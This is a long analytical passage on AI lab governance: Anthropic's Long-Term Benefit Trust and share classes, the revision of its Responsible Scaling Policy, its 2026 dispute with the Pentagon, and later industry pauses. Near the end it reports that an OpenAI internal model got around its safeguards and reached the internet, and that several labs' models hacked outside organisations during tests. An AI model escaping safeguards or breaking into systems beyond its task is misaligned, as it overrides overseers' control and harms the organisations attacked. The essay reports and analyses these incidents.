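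It is harder to say what would have happened without Anthropic. Another start-up might have taken its customers and investors. But OpenAI lost some of the people most likely to support a cautious board when Anthropic's founders left, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 badly needed support from staff.

A company that has to keep up with its rivals at the frontier needs some assurance that it will behave differently from them. Anthropic's founders tried to provide this by changing who controls the company and by promising that it would pause under certain conditions.

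### How the trust got its votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve this purpose.

This legal form protects a cautious board better than it restrains a careless one. Directors who give up profit for the mission have a good defence if shareholders sue. But under Delaware law only shareholders, not people harmed by an Anthropic model, can sue directors for neglecting the mission. In a listed company, those shareholders must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

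In 2023 Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It created Class T shares, which only the trust may hold and which let the trustees elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trust to choose one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The later steps depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats.

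The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The chair, Neil Shah, runs a global health charity. The other three in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Thezvi considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

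The trustees have been slow to use their power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an early LessWrong post, criticized them for not filling an empty board seat or replacing two departed trustees, one of whom, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Another of their appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If these dates are right, the trust's directors were a majority for only a few weeks. After that, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

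Shareholders also kept a way to end the trust. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) finds one key difference between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's: a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the arrangement. Anthropic designed the required majority to rise as the trust gained seats. Loops looked for this override in the certificate of incorporation, the public document that sets out shareholders' rights, but found only a procedure that requires the trust's consent. The override is therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

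Some power to override the trust is reasonable, because five trustees who choose their own successors could also go wrong. But the public could not tell how many votes it would take to dissolve the trust, which exists to protect the public. And if votes depend on the number of shares, the largest investors have the most votes, and they may also have the most to gain from faster development.

### Who can outvote whom

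Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The prospectus it filed that October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026) explains most of them in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders can do |
|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | Cast 50.1% of votes on general matters and elect the directors the trust doesn't choose |
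| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove a majority of directors |
| E | Other employees | Vote on a few special matters |
| A | The public, and the founders as ordinary investors | Share the remaining 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Profit from the shares, but not vote unless the law requires it |

The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares for each founder, or roughly a tenth of the company for all seven together. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1 per cent of the vote, even if Anthropic issues more stock. Any four of the seven can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If fewer than three founders remain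 in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Class F and Class E disappear (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy and cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. If he wanted to release a model they thought was dangerous, they could replace the directors they had chosen, and the new majority could then dismiss him as chief executive. But thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees would vote their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. On that reading, staff and founders could defeat the trustees by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did to defeat their board in 2023.

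If Amodei instead wanted to go slower than investors liked, they could do very little to stop him. Even Google, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, has no general vote. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Outside shareholders could not vote the delay down.

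So Anthropic's founders have more protection from their investors than Hassabis or OpenAI's 2023 board had. They can't plausibly say that shareholders would remove them for being careful. The structure does much less to protect the public if the founders become careless, at least while enough of them stay.

They also still have to pay for computing power. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, found that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud contracts over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two to three years of payments without any revenue. Thezvi puts its total computing commitments closer to $800 billion, which would cut this to between one and two years. Anthropic can therefore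 afford a delay of a few months, but it would eventually run out of money if it stopped selling new models while its rivals carried on.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause if it approached a level before the required safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

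In October 2024 Anthropic changed some details but kept its promise not to train without adequate safeguards. It lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made teams prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. Signs that a model could copy itself and operate on its own would now lead to more testing, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

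### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model be able to show that even top-tier states couldn't steal and misuse it, which would probably take security designed to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of its AI development and regular reports on the risks. It doesn't promise to reach the recommended level of security before it trains or releases such a model.

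Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. An appendix describes three situations:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
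- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Some press reports said that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and others said it would now pause only while it was ahead. Neither mentioned that Anthropic would also delay if its rivals were being more careful.

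The promise doesn't cover the most worrying case, in which several companies are nearly tied and at least one is careless. This may also be the most likely case, given how often the lead changes hands.

Version 3.0 also changes what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Under the old policy, it had to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were good enough. Now it has to stop only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. A company can rarely prove that no rival is about to catch up, so the policy will usually allow Anthropic to carry on when it is unsure.

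Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found that it could no longer say in detail what tests or safeguards future models would need, and that fixed lists of controls were too rigid.

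In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can usually approve the report on their own. Companies in a race are most likely to justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. If Anthropic relies largely on that kind of argument, the board and the trust must both approve, which gives the trust a veto.

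### Was it ever a constraint?

Critics say that a promise to pause matters only if keeping it would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise because that was about to happen. The policy partly supports this view. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing alone, "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It changed the promise openly, before it had to choose between keeping it and breaking it. That was more honest than breaking it, but it gives little reason to trust the next promise.

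*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post by an Anthropic employee who takes much of the responsibility for the change, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making commitments it couldn't back out of, and that this was Anthropic's fault. One commenter quotes an earlier explanation of such policies, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and thinks it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

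The author's defence is fair about the text, but it means Anthropic had been getting credit for a stronger promise than it made. Some recruits may have turned down other offers because they believed the stronger promise. Anthropic's board could also amend the policy at any time, whereas Ulysses had a crew with orders not to untie him.

The RSP did constrain Anthropic at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters, access controls and tighter security with a new model, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic counts the pressure to finish such work on time as one of the policy's successes. The promise seems to have worked when Anthropic could meet its conditions with money and effort. But Anthropic had not yet faced a case in which it could not put the required safeguards in place and had to stop in order to comply.

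The defenders also argue that a lone pause lets less careful rivals take the lead. This argument is most convincing for a long pause by a company with a short lead. It is weaker for a short pause, which did the leader very little harm in Fudenberg and Koh's example, and it has little bearing on accidents inside the company that pauses. Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise, such as waiting up to three months for missing safeguards whatever its rivals did. Instead it gave up the unconditional promise entirely, and in November it delayed training for about half that long without having promised to.

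If Anthropic's example influences other companies, as its founders believe, its decision to drop the promise to pause will influence them too. A rival that wants to drop an expensive commitment can now cite the most safety-minded developer as a precedent.

### What makes a promise last

Anthropic's promises are easier to judge beside those that Google and OpenAI made.

| Promise | Who can change it | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
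|---|---|---|---|
| Google's promise of an ethics board for DeepMind (2014) | Google, in practice | Nobody outside | DeepMind's goodwill |
| OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety (2023) | OpenAI | Nobody outside | Some leading safety researchers |
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Its board, after consulting the trust | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation with staff, customers and officials |
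| OpenAI's conditions on safety decisions (2025) | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The attorneys general | Legal action |
| The trust's right to elect most of Anthropic's board | A large majority of other voters, or shareholders and the trust together | The courts, if someone sues | A judge could reverse the decision |

The power to amend the rules seems to matter most. Anthropic's board never had to break the 2023 promise, because it could rewrite it. The board can also amend the rule that gives the trust a veto over risk reports, after consulting the trustees. The trustees could respond by replacing the directors, but they would have to act faster than they have in filling empty seats. Outside enforcement can be weakened too. One person interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen their conditions to make a share sale easier.

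Anthropic has strong legal rules about who makes its decisions but very few about what they decide. This is understandable, because nobody in 2021 could have written a sensible list of safeguards for the models of 2026, and a bad rule that no one can change is also dangerous. The promise to pause therefore depends on the founders and trustees continuing to care about it.

Verification is improving slowly. An outside reviewer checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. An outside expert must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. Anthropic otherwise reports on its own progress. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of its new safety goals, one of which was to launch the security research projects, which is much easier than making a model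 secure.

It is hard to measure here how much breaking a promise harms a company, because Anthropic withdrew its promise legally and kept growing. Its best protection may be its employees, who receive the full risk reports, can report violations anonymously, and remain free to criticise the company's safety record after they leave. But they too now have a financial stake in the company, through shares with a publicly known price.

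A promise also lasts longer if it is worth keeping even when rivals don't keep theirs. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that pausing alone would do little good if others raced on. That reasoning applies less well to refusing to take part in something the company considers wrong. In the same month, Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite threats from the Pentagon.

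## Governments that demand access and speed, 2018–2026

Google turned the Pentagon down before Anthropic did. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google quietly joined it. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Pichai also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

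Google gave up a contract that an executive had told staff was worth only $9 million, and losing researchers would have hurt the company far more. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon gave it a $480 million contract for the system that grew out of Maven. Google's refusal kept its own technology out of the project, but it fails the action test because the Pentagon still got what it wanted.

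Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who in 2014 had asked Google to keep DeepMind's AI out of military hands, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post cited a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should win it. Google could delete the pledge because it had made it only to itself and its staff. Employees protested again in 2026, but Google took the Pentagon's contract.

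### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic was keener on military work than Google's staff had been in 2018. American defence and intelligence agencies began using its language model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it had only the contract to rely on.

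That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations that followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, searching millions of people's records may be legal today only because no agency ever had enough staff to attempt it.

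On 24 February 2026 Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

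These threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both too dangerous to use and indispensable. The second was the more serious threat to Amodei's latitude, because a compulsory order would take the decision away from the company, while losing a customer would still leave it free to decide what it sells to everyone else.

Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which both work for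 the military and supply Anthropic's computing power. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law that Congress passed after concerns it raised in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
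| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

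Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the Pentagon installed them, and the government backed away from the claim.

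The government was left arguing that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael's memo had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason, which Lin treated as direct evidence of retaliation. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here". He is unlikely to have written that to a company he believed was planning sabotage. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, but in that case accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the risk.

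The D.C. Circuit applied a broader law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude in the ordinary sense of the word whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, so the law covered the company. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On free speech, they found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

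*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also relied on Claude's refusals of tasks from government users and on a dispute over its use in an overseas operation. Both courts knew of such incidents, and Lin thought they amounted to very little. In one, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation while talking to a contractor, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit considered it enough that something similar could happen again.

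Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic cited her dissent when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

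This is a serious problem with the ruling, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The law also requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do. But if judges defer to the Pentagon on these findings too, the requirements will protect a supplier only while it is on good terms with the Pentagon.

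On 18 November, the Trump administration opposed a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one because it has overturned three major pro-government rulings since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Other federal agencies may use Claude, and so may contractors on non-Pentagon work.

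### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's best argument is about democratic control of the armed forces more than sabotage. In a democracy, elected officials and the people they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, within laws that Congress makes and courts apply, and nobody elected Amodei. If Anthropic can rule out autonomous weapons because it considers them unsafe, another supplier could rule out operations against a country where it has customers. A commander would have to know the terms of every company whose software he used. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company to get an exception to either limit, a requirement that would alarm anyone planning for a war.

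Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Katsas similarly wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology is a job for the president and the secretary of war.

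This is a good argument for buying from someone else. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument is weaker as a reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unconnected with the military, as Hegseth first tried to do. The ban that the D.C. Circuit upheld, on contractors using Claude in Pentagon work, falls somewhere in between. It has a sensible purpose, because a weapon that depends on Claude would be subject to Anthropic's limits even if the Pentagon never dealt with Anthropic.

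The word "lawful" also protects the public less than it seems to, because it leaves the decision to laws that Congress mostly wrote before anyone could automate surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by legislating on both uses, and that limit would bind every supplier, whatever its chief executive believed. Without such a law, the Pentagon remained free to use another company's model for everything Anthropic objected to, so Anthropic's refusal to sell was not the veto that Hegseth called it.

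### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it, and one partner had moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. By October, Anthropic said the blacklisting had already cost it billions, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

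These are Anthropic's own figures, and it had a reason to make them large, since a company seeking an emergency order has to show serious harm. The first estimate also assumed a much wider ban than the one that survived. On 26 March, less than a month after Trump's announcement, Lin blocked the government's measures under section 3252 and the orders of 27 February. Even so, the claim is plausible. Anthropic's main risk was losing business beyond the $200 million agreement, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon and may prefer to drop Claude entirely rather than keep it out of that work.

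Anthropic could evidently bear the loss. Its revenue kept growing, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale in history, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The shares rose 17 per cent on their first day. The next morning Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, and the shares fell back towards the offer price, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. New shares often swing this much, so it is hard to know whether his remark contributed to the fall.

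So Amodei had room to refuse, since he kept both his job and the company's money, but the courts helped him. If they had let Hegseth's first order stand and officials had enforced it literally, Anthropic might have lost its cloud suppliers. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation in April, it described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The same designation would have ruined a smaller company that depended on defence contracts.

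Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and began sharing it with selected organisations so they could fix the flaws in their own. Within weeks, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how they might work together, and the National Security Agency had reportedly started using the model. This supports the founders' belief that governments listen to companies at the frontier when they wouldn't listen to others, though any developer can use the same argument to justify racing.

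The heads of OpenAI and Google accepted terms that Amodei rejected, so another technology executive in his job might well have signed. One of his co-founders probably would not have, because they share his views. Anthropic argued in court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which they started it. On the actor test, the refusal was therefore due to who runs Anthropic, but perhaps not to Amodei in particular.

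Anthropic's refusal mostly fails the action test. Hegseth could do without Anthropic because he had other suppliers, one of which signed the same day. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon was "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon got what it had asked for; if not, his refusal may have helped to win a limit in OpenAI's contract. The outcome might have been different if OpenAI and Google had also refused, though Hegseth could then have used the Defense Production Act.

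The refusal kept Claude out of the two uses, but eventually also out of military work that Anthropic had been happy to support. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, but Michael said in November that it no longer did so for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, although the court record shows that by early 2026 the company was insisting on only two limits. Whichever account is right, Anthropic now has less influence over how the American military uses AI than it had in 2025.

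The dispute may matter more for what other companies learned from it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers. A chief executive considering limits of her own can see that Anthropic survived, but also that it spent most of a year in court over two contract clauses.

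### Company heads in China

The heads of Chinese companies have far less protection against the state. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later the regulators halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant, two days before trading was due to begin, and Ma largely disappeared from public view for three months. Amodei publicly defied the president and the defence secretary, sued the government, won one of his two cases, and listed his company's shares nine months later.

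The Chinese state also has less visible ways to control companies. State investors hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake comes with a board seat. A 2017 law requires every organisation to assist state intelligence work. Since 2023 companies have had to register AI services with regulators before offering them to the public, mainly so that officials can check the political content.

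Much less is known about how this affects the people who run Chinese AI developers. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek with money from his own hedge fund, so at first he had fewer investors to please than Altman or Amodei. But after DeepSeek's models became famous in early 2025, press reports said that some of its staff could no longer travel abroad freely. In August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed it. In that case, the government's desire for independence from American suppliers slowed a leading developer.

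No Chinese company head is publicly known to have refused to let the army use a model. That is poor evidence that they are all willing, because anyone who refused would have good reason to keep quiet. Their weakness could have one advantage, since a government that can stop a share sale in ten days could also tell all its developers to slow down, and none of them would lose ground to the others.

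### Pressure for speed

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation, which Ferguson examines. It asked Congress to keep state laws from interfering with a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" and not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. In a poll that Ferguson cites, however, 76 per cent of Americans thought AI needed regulation, and 60 per cent of Trump's voters were worried about how fast it was developing.

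Some of the pressure came from the industry itself. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year, with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It argues that regulation would let China pull ahead. When the head of an AI company says that Washington will not allow a slowdown, it is fair to ask how much the industry's own political spending has contributed to Washington's position.

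Even very light oversight was delayed and then weakened. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May setting up a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. He postponed it at the last moment, reportedly because of opposition from David Sacks, his former adviser on AI. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that". On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release.

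A voluntary review does little to help a cautious company. If a developer with a one-month lead submits its model and waits the full 30 days while its rival submits nothing, the two models come out at about the same time. A compulsory review would delay both companies equally and preserve the lead. Trump refused again in September to slow AI development, and the White House Accord that he and six technology executives signed that month is also voluntary.

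The pressure for speed is much weaker than the pressure Anthropic faced over access. Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline and a penalty, but nothing in the framework or the June order penalises a company for training its next model later or testing it longer before release. Washington mostly encourages speed by declining to restrain a cautious company's rivals, so that company can still wait if it can bear the commercial cost.

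## AI developers slow down, July to December 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back models or training in the second half of 2026, though no agreement bound their rivals to do the same. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause covered models that OpenAI meant to release, and gave the company time to secure its training systems and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI's explanation that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow".

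Most of the pauses that followed were also partial. The companies stopped one kind of work and carried on with the rest.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | Release of GPT-6 Astra in early September |
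| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | Training in other environments |
| Meta | A Muse model | Disclosed in September, length unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From late September, end date unclear | Products already on sale |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved on 28 September | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
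| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic | General release of some new advanced models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days per model | Research on alignment, security and safety |
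| Anthropic | Capability work by dozens of technical staff, then by over 100 more | Since the autumn | Capability work by other staff |

Anthropic's delay is a better example of a leader choosing to slow down than OpenAI's pauses are, because Amodei says that no incident or credible fear of one prompted it. OpenAI stopped training in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, as Lotz reports, and most company heads would have stopped after that. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

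Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Most of the staff it moved to safety and security work came from the teams that train and run models, and some were senior technical leaders.

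Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a separate hold on general releases. The 14-day wait gives Anthropic time to study each new model before using it to build better ones, as it increasingly does. Amodei suggests that a law should make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait he was willing to accept for Anthropic alone is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

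### Why slowing down became easier

By 18 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed a misconfigured test by an outside security firm. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

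These incidents made it easier for each company to be cautious. A customer alarmed by an accident at OpenAI could not easily switch to another leading developer with a clean record, and a company that delayed a model could now point to a specific danger. In his September essay, Amodei asked every frontier developer to behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

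He also thought that researchers could now make better use of extra time. He thought the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, so alignment researchers have plenty to work on without a more capable model. This partly answers the argument that slowing down does little for safety because researchers need advanced systems to study.

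Staff pressure had been building since the employees' July statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories warned of a "real risk" that AI would improve too quickly for people to understand or control, and said society might need "the option to buy time". Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reproduces the statement on his website.

The statement may have made it easier for companies to stop, though it did not ask any of them to. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a company that loses one of them may lose months of work. Leaders usually worry that these people will leave for whichever rival has the best model. The signatures from several companies showed each leader that many researchers elsewhere also wanted the option to slow down, so a short delay was less likely to drive their own researchers away. OpenAI's staff had already shown in 2023 that threatening to leave could defeat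 a board, though they did it to bring Altman back.

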